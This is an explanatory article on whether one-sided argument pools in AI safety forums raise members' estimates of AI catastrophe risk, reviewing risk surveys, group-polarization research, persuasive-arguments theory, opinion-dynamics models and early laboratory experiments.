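# One-sided argument pools in AI safety forums and their effect on risk estimates

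## AI safety forums, risk estimates and group polarization

LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum are public discussion websites where people debate, among other topics, whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of their regular writers think the risk is serious, and some estimate that it is very high. Social psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who already lean one way tend to lean further after talking to each other. One explanation, persuasive-arguments theory, is that they hear new arguments mostly for the side they already favour. If arguments that AI is very dangerous outnumber arguments that it is not on these forums, the same process could be raising readers' estimates of the danger, though that would not by itself show whether the estimates are right.

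### The forums and their voting systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the oldest of the sites, in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. He had already written about the subject for some years at Overcoming Bias, a group blog. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. In the LessWrong FAQ, the site's maintainers attribute its large share of AI posts partly to Yudkowsky's essays, which attracted many people who cared about both reasoning and AI safety. Concern about AI was therefore already present in the early readership, rather than arising only from later discussion among neutral readers.

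The team that runs LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, a site for researchers who work on making AI systems safe. User accounts work on both sites, and every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, so the two are closer to one argument pool than to two. An argument pool is all the arguments on a question that are available to a group, whether or not each member knows them. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its writers also discuss global poverty and animal welfare, so readers' attention is divided between AI and other causes.

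Users on all of these sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total, called karma, strongly influences what other people see. LessWrong's home page ranks recent posts by a formula that weighs karma against age, so a well-liked post stays near the top for longer. Moderators also choose about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half of the subscribers typically open the email. A post that gets no votes and isn't curated stays on the site, but probably few people look for it.

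On LessWrong, votes from users with more karma count for more, according to a description of the scale by the user jimrandomh and others. An ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from someone with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, made with a longer click, is worth between one and 16 points, and is worth nine from someone with 10,000 karma. One strong downvote from that user would therefore outweigh ordinary upvotes from eight newcomers. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same scale.

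Users have argued about whether this is wise. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, raises the concern that concentrated karma makes groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people can influence which threads the rest see. Defenders reply that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable. It is also not obvious what karma measures. LessWrong's team tells users to upvote what they want to see more of, which is not quite the same as what they believe, and it has added a separate vote for agreement on comments. Lizka and Ben, of the EA Forum team, once considered renaming the forum's "Top" sorting to make clearer what karma measures. These rules have no built-in preference for arguments about danger, but if voters had even a mild one, people who read from the top would see more of those arguments.

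### How far risk estimates differ

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, which forum users usually call p(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero, as the two ends of the range.

Among surveys of groups, the high estimates come from people close to the forums. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, posted on the EA Forum, gives the answers of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Even these respondents disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

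AI researchers in general give lower estimates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Those answers date from October 2023, a long time ago in this field. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says they had not published the results by October 2025.

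Forecasters' estimates can be even lower. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several kinds of experts, as well as "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, about extinction caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates from AI experts of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

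| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% |
| Existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
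| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The figures in the last column are not all directly comparable, because the safety leaders answered a broader question than the superforecasters did, and four years later. One of the leaders put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Wording does not explain all of the disagreement, though. In the 2022 study, existential-risk experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same year, and their medians still differed about twelvefold (a rough ratio, since the sample included only 15 existential-risk experts). That large disagreement was about the extreme outcome, and superforecasters do consider less extreme harm from AI likely. In the 2026 survey,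 the Forecasting Research Institute found that their median for an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among the experts.

The communities also seem to know different things. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, but this is weak evidence because they made up only 9% of the sample and most of them came through a single fellowship. In the larger survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the AI researchers who answered the question thought that people's concerns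 about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Each side therefore has some reason to think the other has not heard its case. An argument is pro-risk if accepting it would raise one's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and anti-risk if accepting it would lower that estimate. The forums may have too few anti-risk arguments, and a machine-learning conference may have too few pro-risk ones. Anyone who asks how a one-sided pool affects forum members should be willing to ask the same about conference attendees.

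### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, then a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. His participants advised fictional characters on whether to take a gamble, stating the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend it. They first answered alone, then discussed the cases in groups of about five and agreed on an answer. On average, the groups accepted longer odds than their members had alone. Gould and Walker note in *Group Polarization* (2019) that earlier work had suggested groups settle near the average of their members' opinions, and that Stoner's "risky shift" prompted a great deal of further research.

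Researchers also found that they could write cases on which discussion made people more cautious. Discussion strengthened whichever preference the group started with, for the gamble or for caution. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in attitudes unrelated to gambling. After discussion, French students liked their president, whom they already favoured, even more, and their poor opinion of Americans got worse. Psychologists now call this group polarization, the tendency of discussion to move a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned.

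In group polarization, a single group moves together towards a more extreme view, whereas in ordinary speech polarization means a split into hostile camps. Suppose five people who lean towards a proposal rate it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from −10 to +10, an average of 3. If discussion only pulled everyone towards the group's average, they would finish near 3. With polarization, their average would rise to 4 or 5, and their ratings would probably be closer together as well.

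Applying this to AI takes some care because "risk" in Stoner's experiment meant willingness to gamble, whereas a risk estimate is a belief about how likely a disaster is. People who persuade each other to raise their p(doom) may well become more cautious about building AI. It is also unclear what "leaning" means on a probability scale. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks humanity will probably be fine, but is still far above the median superforecaster. Persuasive-arguments theory avoids this second problem because it predicts the direction of the shift from the balance of new and convincing arguments, which requires no neutral midpoint.

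### Three ways to arrive at a high estimate

Suppose the regulars on a forum have a much higher average p(doom) than outsiders. One possible explanation is that they read arguments that were new to them and were persuaded.

Another is social comparison, in which people shift because they learn where others stand and adjust to the group's norm. Gould and Walker describe two versions. In the first, people initially soften their opinions because they misjudge what others think. A new member who privately puts the risk at 30% might say 10% to avoid looking odd, then stop hedging after noticing that the regulars say 30% without embarrassment. In the second, people want to stand out in a direction the group approves of, so they go a little further than the average, which moves the average. Neither version requires people to exchange arguments. Learning other people's positions is sometimes enough,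 and forum users share theirs when they mention their p(doom) in passing.

The remaining possibility is member selection, where the average estimate changes because people join or leave. Suppose five members of a forum put the risk at 5% and five put it at 40%, for an average of 22.5%. If three of the members at 5% leave, the average rises to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind.

These routes can all operate at once, and a single poll will not separate them. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* describes its respondents as a self-selected group who have probably already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated attention. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders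 in the field think. That complaint combines selection, persuasion and deference to status. It was mainly about the respondents' enthusiasm for work on people using AI to seize power, not their p(doom), and a co-author replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Settling the matter would require earlier answers from the same people to the same questions.

The link that Field found between familiarity and concern has the same weakness. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about it.

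### The hypothesis in four links

The idea that one-sided argument pools raise risk estimates is a claim about persuasion. It breaks down into a chain:

1. The pool is skewed. Pro-risk arguments outnumber anti-risk arguments in what the forum circulates, or are more convincing. This imbalance is the argument asymmetry.
2. Members meet the skewed part. What they actually read is one-sided, whatever may be lying in the archive.
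3. What they meet is new to them. A novel argument, in this sense, is one new to the person who hears it, however old it is in the literature.
4. They update on it. Having read the argument, they state a higher probability than before.

Researchers can test each link separately. They can collect posts and classify the arguments to see whether one side dominates. They also need data on what people view, since a front page that favors one side would skew what people read even if the archive were balanced. They can ask members which arguments they already knew. To measure the effect on risk estimates, they can collect estimates before and after people read something, ideally with the readings assigned at random.

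All four links have to hold for the same people. If one fails, persuasion by a skewed pool cannot have raised those people's estimates, and a high average needs another explanation. The third link, that the arguments are new to the reader, is easy to overlook. Someone who has read LessWrong for ten years has presumably seen most of its standard arguments, so another restatement should change their estimate little, whereas a newcomer may see dozens of new arguments in a month. If the hypothesis is right, estimates should rise early in a person's membership and then level off, unless writers keep producing new arguments or repetition has an effect of its own.

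Nobody in the chain has to conform or argue in bad faith. A writer posts an argument because it seems sound, voters upvote it because they found it interesting, and a reader who has never seen it considers it on its merits and adjusts their estimate a little. The average estimate can still rise, because the reader sees an uneven sample of the arguments that could be made. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a similar worry about AI risk in a 2023 essay. The unevenness may also have a good cause. An astronomy forum has few arguments for a flat Earth, and this doesn't make its members any less informed. If AI really is very dangerous, people who think about it carefully should come up with more good arguments that the risk is high than that it is low, so all four links could hold on a forum whose estimates were correct, or even too low.

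## How exchanging arguments can shift a group's opinion

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive-arguments theory in the 1970s. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), they argued that exchanging arguments is enough to explain group polarization, against critics who thought that social comparison also contributed. Only experiments can settle that dispute, but working through the mechanism with simple arithmetic shows that a one-sided argument pool moves a group's average only if some further condition holds.

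### Samples, balances and new arguments

The theory assumes that a culture has a pool of arguments on most familiar questions, some on each side, and that nobody knows all of them. Each member of a group knows a sample of the pool, and their opinion depends on the balance of arguments in that sample. For example, someone who knows four good reasons to take a job abroad and one good reason to stay at home will lean towards going. During discussion, members share some of the arguments they know. An argument changes a listener's balance, and therefore their opinion, only if they didn't already know it. The group's average opinion moves if its members learn more new arguments, or better ones, for one side than for the other.

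This explains why groups tend to move further the way they already lean. Suppose 70% of the arguments in the pool favour going abroad. Most members' samples will then favour going, so the group will lean that way before anyone speaks. The arguments each member has yet to hear come from the same pool, so about 70% of those favour going too, and hearing them moves the group further in that direction.

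The number of arguments exchanged is only one factor in a group's shift. *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) lists the experimental findings that support the theory, including that the shift correlates with both how persuasive and how novel the arguments are. One strong new argument could therefore outweigh three weak ones. The examples below treat all arguments as equally persuasive, which is unrealistic but keeps the sums easy.

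### Seven arguments against four

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example based on Burnstein and Vinokur's analysis. Three people must choose between A and B. The pool contains seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. What varies is who knows which arguments before the discussion. Stasser and Titus set out four possible distributions:

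- **All shared.** Everyone knows all eleven arguments.
- **Unbiased.** Everyone knows one argument for A and one for B. Each person also knows two arguments for A and one for B that the others don't.
- **Mildly biased.** Everyone knows all four arguments for B and four of those for A. Each person also knows one further argument for A that the others don't.
- **Severely biased.** Everyone knows all four arguments for B but only one for A. Each person also knows two arguments for A that the others don't.

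If the three then tell each other everything, each will know the whole pool of seven arguments for A and four for B. How far their opinions move depends on where they started and on how they turn a balance of arguments into an opinion. Their opinions might follow the proportion of known arguments that favour A, or they might follow A's lead, which is the number of arguments for A minus the number for B.

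| Distribution | Each member before | Each member after | Proportion for A | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 7:4 | 7:4 | 63.6%, no change | 3, no change |
| Unbiased | 3:2 | 7:4 | 60.0% to 63.6% (+3.6 points) | 1 to 3 (+2) |
| Mildly biased | 5:4 | 7:4 | 55.6% to 63.6% (+8.1 points) | 1 to 3 (+2) |
| Severely biased | 3:4 | 7:4 | 42.9% to 63.6% (+20.8 points) | −1 to 3 (+4) |

When every member already knows all the arguments, nobody changes their opinion, although the pool favours A by almost two to one. Stasser and Titus suggest that discussion might make members more confident, because they learn that they have missed nothing, but it gives them little reason to change their preference.

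The unbiased and mildly biased distributions probably lead to group polarization. The members start out preferring A, learn more new arguments for A than for B, and end up preferring A more strongly. With the severely biased distribution, the members start out preferring B and should end up preferring A, which is the opposite of group polarization. The same theory predicts both outcomes. Its predictions depend on which new arguments people hear, and these usually, but not always, favour the side the group already prefers. On a forum where most people's risk estimates were high, a full exchange could lower the average if the arguments that few members knew were mostly anti-risk.

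### When the proportion and the lead disagree

Both rules give the same direction of movement in the table, but different sizes. The unbiased and mildly biased groups move equally far under the rule based on A's lead, but the mildly biased group moves more than twice as far as the unbiased one under the rule based on the proportion.

The rules also predict shifts in opposite directions if the unbiased distribution lacks the one argument for B that everyone knows. Each member then starts with three arguments for A and one for B, and the whole pool contains seven for A and three for B. After a full exchange, the proportion for A has fallen from 75% to 70%, while A's lead has grown from 2 to 4. The rule based on the proportion therefore predicts that the discussion makes the members more moderate, and the rule based on the lead predicts that it makes them more extreme.

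At least when members all start with the same numbers of arguments as each other, as they do here, the proportion for A rises if they initially know a smaller share of the arguments for A than of those for B. In the original unbiased distribution, each person knows three of the seven arguments for A (43%) and two of the four for B (50%), so the proportion rises. Without the shared argument for B, each person still knows 43% of the arguments for A but only 33% of those for B, so it falls. A's lead grows if each member has more arguments left to learn for A than for B. In both versions, each person learns four new arguments for A and two for B, so the lead grows by two.

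The difference matters for AI safety forums, where regular members may know the standard pro-risk arguments better than the anti-risk ones. If opinion depends on the proportion of known arguments that are pro-risk, a thorough exchange should lower the group's average risk estimate, even if most arguments in the pool are pro-risk. If opinion depends on how many more pro-risk than anti-risk arguments people know, the average could still rise, provided that enough unfamiliar pro-risk arguments remained for members to learn.

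If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, the lead (the number for A minus the number for B) is a better guide than the proportion for A. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each argument for A doubles the odds that A is right while each argument for B halves them. Three arguments for A and one for B give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Seven for A and three for B give 16 to 1, or 94%, although the proportion for A has fallen from 75% to 70%. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, uses the term "directional updating" for models in which each message pushes an opinion in the message's own direction, whatever the listener thought before. The review includes Bayesian-like learning among these models and notes that they can reproduce group polarization.

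Arguments on a real question are rarely independent, though. Proietti objects that classifying them only as pro or con is too simple, since one argument may support a second and undermine a third. For example, several arguments for a high risk estimate might all rely on instrumental convergence. Someone who counted them separately would count the same consideration several times, and one good objection to instrumental convergence would weaken them all. The more the arguments overlap, the less a growing lead for one side should change anyone's estimate. People may not follow either rule exactly, and modellers have used both kinds of rule.

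### A one-sided pool that moves nobody

Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation*, analysed a very simple version of the theory. Each simulated person, or agent, holds a fixed number of arguments, M, each either pro or con. An agent's opinion depends on the proportion that are pro. When one agent influences another, the listener discards a random argument of its own and then copies a random one from the speaker.

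Say that the listener's proportion of pro arguments is p and the speaker's is q. There are three possible results:

- The listener discards a con argument and copies a pro argument. This happens with probability (1 − p)q, and the listener's proportion rises by 1/M.
- The listener discards a pro argument and copies a con argument. This happens with probability p(1 − q), and the listener's proportion falls by 1/M.
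- The listener discards and copies arguments on the same side, and its proportion stays the same.

The expected change in the listener's proportion is therefore

[(1 − p)q − p(1 − q)] / M = (q − p) / M.

The pq terms cancel, and on average the listener moves a little towards the speaker. The two agents are equally likely to be the listener, and when they swap roles the expected change is (p − q)/M, which exactly offsets the first. Since this is true of every pair, the group's average proportion of pro arguments has no tendency to rise or fall.

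Suppose each agent has five arguments. The listener has three pro arguments and the speaker has two. The listener gains a pro argument with probability 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%, and loses one with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, so it loses 0.2 of a pro argument on average. When the other agent listens, it gains 0.2 on average.

A one-sided pool is not enough to produce group polarization. If 80% of a group's arguments are pro, the expected average stays at 80% however long its members exchange arguments, and the same is true of any other starting share. The average in any one small group will still fluctuate, because the gains and losses cancel only over many exchanges.

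Individual members can still become more extreme. Pedraza and colleagues show that if agents choose their partners without regard to opinion, the proportions of pro arguments they hold settle into a binomial distribution, as if each agent's arguments had been drawn at random from the pool. If everyone starts with four pro arguments out of five, then after enough exchanges about 33% of the agents will have reached the extreme of five, 41% will have four, and 26% will have three or fewer. The average will still be four. A few very high estimates of risk on a forum would therefore not show that discussion had raised the average.

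The model leaves out the novelty of arguments, which Burnstein and Vinokur considered essential. Its arguments differ only in being pro or con, so an agent cannot distinguish a new argument from one it has already encountered. An agent also discards an argument every time it takes one in, so it never accumulates more arguments for the side it favours.

### What makes the average move

The seven-against-four example showed one way out of this stalemate. If fewer people know the arguments for one side, those arguments are more often new to the listener, and a full exchange raises that side's share. This cannot happen in the model of Pedraza and colleagues, which has no arguments that people can recognise as new or familiar.

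A group's opinion can also shift when people voice mainly their own side. If a speaker offers a pro argument with probability v, regardless of the proportion of pro arguments they hold, the expected change in the listener's proportion becomes (v − p)/M. In the earlier example, everyone has four pro arguments out of five. If speakers chose at random, v would be 80% and nothing would change on average. If they always argued for the side they preferred, v would be 100%, and each exchange would raise the listener's proportion by an average of four percentage points. The con arguments would gradually disappear from the group, even though everyone knew one at the start.

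Stasser and Titus give two reasons to expect people to raise arguments for what they already prefer. Information that fits a person's preference comes to mind more easily, and group members tend to expect each other to argue for what they prefer. They also point out that an argument is more likely to come up if more people know it, because only one of them has to mention it. If each person who knows an argument has a 30% chance of raising it, an argument known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and an argument known to three people comes up about 66% of the time.

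This makes a full exchange hard to achieve in practice. In the severely biased distribution, if each member has a 30% chance of raising each argument they know, the group will mention about 2.5 of the seven arguments for A and 2.6 of the four for B. Each member will hear only 1.2 new arguments for A on average, enough to shift their balance of arguments for A and B from 3:4 to 4.2:4. If members raise each argument for A only 10% of the time because they prefer B, the balance will reach only 3.4:4 and they will still prefer B. In Stasser and Titus's own experiment, groups mostly kept to the candidate whom most members had favoured beforehand.

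People who argue for their own side need not be irrational or dishonest. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, simulated debates between agents who followed rules of rational argument and changed their beliefs when others' arguments required it. The agents' beliefs moved apart most when they kept strengthening their own positions, and came closer together when they considered the others' beliefs when choosing their arguments. Kopecky measured the split within the group, not the movement of its average, but the result also suggests that a group's opinions depend on which arguments people choose to voice.

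A group's opinion can also shift because listeners accept some arguments more readily than others. In the model in *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias* (2024), an agent accepts an argument with a probability above one half if it fits the agent's current opinion, and below one half if it conflicts. If agents who held 80% pro arguments accepted pro arguments 60% of the time and con arguments 40% of the time, swaps that raised their proportion of pro arguments would be one and a half times as common as swaps that lowered it. There is some evidence that people behave like this. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, compared such a model with data on people's opinions of six ways of generating electricity. The model closely matched the distribution of opinions when agents had a moderate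 bias in how they processed arguments and received balanced information from outside the group. It also explained better than earlier models how individuals' opinions changed after they read arguments.

With biased speaking or biased listening, a group that leaned one way would circulate, or accept, mostly the arguments for that side even if the pool of available arguments were balanced. Finding equal numbers of pro-risk and anti-risk posts in a forum's archive would therefore not show that members were hearing or absorbing both sides equally.

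A group's opinion can also shift if people remember what they hear and judge by the lead, which is the number of arguments for one side minus the number for the other. Suppose a pool contains six arguments for A and three for B, and each of three people knows a different two for A and one for B. After they share all their arguments, the proportion for A is still two-thirds, but A's lead has grown from 1 to 3. A representative sample of a one-sided pool is therefore enough to push a group further toward the favored side, because people who judge by the lead treat more arguments in the same ratio as more evidence.

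Simulations that build in a preference for new arguments have not produced a large effect. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) simulated discussions between agents that followed written instructions. Telling the agents that they find it easier to agree with an argument they have not heard before changed the group's shift by 0.19 scale points. Without this instruction, the average shift was close to zero, but it varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 0.56. The effect of novelty was therefore smaller than the ordinary variation between set-ups, and agents that follow an instruction are a poor substitute for people.

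### Forgetting and like-minded partners

Researchers have also used the theory to explain how groups split into two opposing camps. *The Role of Argument Strength and Informational Biases in Polarization* (Proietti and Chiarella, 2023) calls this split "bi-polarization".

The best-known model of how a group splits is in Mäs and Flache's *Differentiation without Distancing* (2013). Earlier models mostly assumed that people shift their opinions away from those of people they dislike, for which the evidence was mixed. Mäs and Flache wanted to know whether exchanging arguments could cause a split without this assumption. In their model, a pro argument counts as +1 and a con argument as −1. An agent's opinion is the average of the arguments it currently considers relevant, so it depends only on the proportion that are pro. An agent with six pro arguments has an opinion of +1, and one with three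 of each has an opinion of 0.

The simulation runs one conversation at a time. The program picks an agent at random, then a partner for it, favouring partners with similar opinions. Sociologists call this preference homophily, and a setting called h controls its strength. The agent hears one of the partner's relevant arguments, chosen at random. If the argument is new to it, the agent adopts it and forgets the one it has gone longest without hearing, so the number of arguments it considers stays the same. If the agent already had the argument in mind, the only change is that the argument now counts as recently heard.

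In one simulation run, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 agents five pro and five con arguments, out of 30 available on each side, so every agent began with an opinion of exactly 0. If the agents had simply averaged their opinions, those opinions would never have changed. But in this model they exchanged arguments, and because they held the same opinion for different reasons, they could still learn new arguments from each other. Some agents by chance picked up a pro argument and forgot a con argument. They then preferred partners who also leaned pro, and those partners mostly had pro arguments to offer. With a very strong preference for similar partners (homophily, h = 9), the population had almost entirely split after 30,000 conversations into two camps of about equal size, at +1 and −1.

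Whether the group splits depends on the strength of homophily, h. Mäs and Flache ran 500 simulations at each of several values of h, with 20 agents who each considered six arguments out of 40. Below h = 3, every run ended in agreement. At h = 3, one run ended in a split, and splits became more common as h rose. When partners are less alike, agents keep learning counterarguments and passing them on to others in their camp, which draws the camps back together.

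Homophily polarizes a population without shifting its average opinion. In the model of Pedraza and colleagues, the average stays constant even when agents prefer similar partners, because each member of a pair is as willing to listen as the other. If each agent holds two arguments and 80% of all the arguments are pro, any degree of homophily eventually leaves 80% of the agents with only pro arguments and 20% with only con arguments. The overall average is still 80% pro, but someone who studied only the larger camp would find only pro arguments. Similarly, AI safety forums could become more worried while machine-learning researchers became less worried, with no change in the average across both groups.

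Forgetting, by contrast, shrinks the pool. When a run with 20 agents ends in agreement, all of them rely on the same six arguments. The other 34 are no longer used and cannot return, because agents pass on only the arguments they currently consider relevant. The remaining six need not be evenly divided between the two sides, so a group that started with a balanced pool can end with an unbalanced one by chance.

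Mäs and Flache also considered what happens if nobody forgets, since participants in their laboratory experiment could always see a list of the arguments they had received. Like-minded partners still push each other towards the extremes at first, but later conversations with the other side bring them back. If the exchange goes on long enough, everyone learns every argument and adopts the opinion that the whole pool supports. In their set-up this opinion is moderate, because the pool is balanced. In a pool of seven pro arguments and four con, the final opinion would be (7 − 4)/11, or about +0.27.

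### From a small group to a forum

The people in these models take turns speaking and listening, but on a forum a few people write and many more only read. This removes the symmetry that kept the average constant in the model of Pedraza and colleagues. A reader still moves towards the writer by (q − p)/M, but the writer doesn't move the opposite way to cancel it.

In a hypothetical forum, ten writers know arguments that are 80% pro-risk, and 1,000 readers know arguments that are 60% pro-risk. The average across all 1,010 people starts just above 60%. If the readers learn only from the writers, and the writers learn nothing from the readers, the average will approach 80%. This happens even if the writers choose at random which of their arguments to share. If 40% of the writers' arguments were pro-risk, the same process would lower the readers' average. A forum's average should therefore depend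 heavily on which arguments its most-read writers know. Comments partly offset this effect because writers do read them, and a single sceptic with an unfamiliar argument can reach far more people on a forum than in a face-to-face discussion.

A forum also keeps its old posts, so it doesn't lose arguments the way Mäs and Flache's simulations did, where 34 out of 40 disappeared from the pool. A reader who has forgotten an argument can look it up. But nobody reads the whole archive, so the balance of the arguments that readers know may differ from the archive's, whereas in the version of the model without forgetting, everyone ends up with the whole pool.

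A small group can run out of new arguments within an hour, whereas a forum's writers keep adding them. How this affects long-standing readers depends on how people turn arguments into opinions. A reader might learn seven pro-risk arguments and four anti-risk ones, then keep reading until the totals are 70 and 40. If opinion depends on the proportion of arguments on each side, the last 99 make no difference, but if it depends on how many more pro-risk arguments the reader knows, the reader's risk estimate should keep rising as that difference grows from 3 to 30.

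Forum users also receive votes on what they write, which could change their opinions without any exchange of arguments. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, modelled agents who become more attached to an opinion when others approve of it and less attached when others disapprove. A closely connected group that leaned one way at the start became more extreme, although its members learned no new arguments. Upvotes might have this effect on people who post about AI risk, and could raise their estimates even after they stop learning anything new. The evidence for this mechanism is also limited. Banisch and Shamon mention a later experiment that tried to measure directly whether social approval strengthens opinions, but its results were inconclusive.

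## Laboratory tests of the theory

To test persuasive-arguments theory, a researcher has to change which arguments people hear without changing what they know about other people's opinions. This is hard because someone who argues for a gamble usually reveals that they favour it. Most of the attempts date from the 1970s and use choice dilemmas, the questions about gambles from Stoner's experiment. Groups usually shift towards the gamble on "risky" dilemmas and towards caution on "cautious" ones. Hale (1984) reviewed this work and added two experiments in *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*. The studies give good evidence that arguments move opinions, but much weaker evidence that only arguments do.

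### The balance of arguments

In the first of three experiments published in 1974, Ebbesen and Bowers counted the arguments for risk and for caution that groups made while discussing twelve choice dilemmas. The proportion of arguments for risk had a correlation of 0.83 with the shift in choices that followed, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This doesn't establish that the arguments caused the shift, since people who are already coming to favor a gamble probably talk more about its benefits. Ebbesen and Bowers therefore also played participants audiotaped discussions in which they had set the share of arguments for risk, at four levels from 10% to 90%. According to Hale, that share predicted both the direction and the size of the shift in participants' choices.

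Silverthorne had reported a similar result in 1971. Participants had to produce arguments for the gamble, for caution, or for both in equal proportion. When the arguments went against the direction in which opinions usually shifted on a dilemma, the shift reversed. When the two sides had roughly equal numbers of arguments, opinions hardly moved, whether the dilemma usually produced a shift toward risk or toward caution. Discussion therefore doesn't push people in a fixed direction on a given question. If forums work in the same way, a group of worried people who heard equal numbers of pro-risk and anti-risk arguments should shift very little.

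Producing one-sided arguments may shift people's views even when they work alone. *Information weighting, familiarization, and the risky shift* describes an experiment in which 160 people worked alone or in groups of five. Some developed arguments only in favour of the gamble on six dilemmas, while others did tasks unrelated to risk. Those who argued for the gamble became more willing to gamble, and people working alone shifted as much as people in groups. Someone who drafts a long post on why AI is dangerous might similarly raise their own risk estimate before anyone else has read it.

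### The number of arguments

If people judge by how many more arguments one side has than the other, rather than by the ratio, hearing more arguments in the same ratio should shift their views further.

Burnstein, Vinokur and Trope (1973) gave people either five or 25 arguments and told them the positions of either one or five other people. Hale reports that people shifted more when they received more arguments. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied the number and persuasiveness of the arguments people received and found that both mattered.

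Larger numbers of arguments had more effect, which was a problem for one version of the theory, in which a person's opinion is a weighted average of the arguments they know. If each argument has a persuasiveness of +3 and all count equally, two arguments average +3, and so do six. Adding them up would instead give +6 for two and +18 for six. Hinsz and Davis therefore concluded that the weighted-average version was incomplete.

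Someone might also compromise between averaging and adding by averaging the arguments together with their own starting opinion. If that opinion is 0 and counts as much as one argument, two arguments of +3 move the person to +2, six move them to about +2.6, and no number takes them past +3. Because each argument adds less than the one before, the estimates of people who have read a forum for years should level off, whereas adding would let them keep rising. Even 25 arguments are far fewer than a regular reader meets in a year, so a short laboratory session is a poor guide to which happens.

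### Arguments without known positions

Several of these experiments do not separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of learning what the majority thinks. Roberts and Castore (1972), for example, showed people videotaped discussions in which one side had both more arguments and more speakers. The viewers moved towards the majority's side, as both persuasive-arguments theory and social comparison theory would predict.

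In two experiments published in 1973, Burnstein and Vinokur tried to separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of knowing other people's positions. In one, they told participants that some people would have to argue for positions they did not hold, so listeners could not know whether a speaker believed an argument. In the most important condition, everyone was in fact defending their real position. Opinions shifted significantly on all but one of the dilemmas, which suggests that arguments can change opinions even when listeners cannot tell where the speakers stand.

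The psychologists Sanders and Baron doubted that the disguise had worked. According to Hale, they pointed out that only 14% of the participants had no idea what positions the others were arguing for, and that 23% had correctly guessed that everyone was sincere. When Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment, they found a shift on only one of five dilemmas. This failure is probably the more serious problem, because it puts the basic result in doubt as well as its interpretation.

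In the other experiment, Burnstein and Vinokur told everyone to argue for the mirror image of their true position. Listeners could work out what the speakers really thought, but the arguments they heard supported the opposite position. On the cautious dilemmas, taken together, participants shifted towards risk, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a shift towards caution on the risky dilemmas, but Hale reports a small, statistically insignificant shift towards risk. Sanders and Baron added that no single cautious dilemma showed a significant effect, and that playing a role might itself have changed people's minds. Hale found the point about role-playing less convincing, since people who play a role have to think of new arguments, and the theory predicts that new arguments will persuade them.

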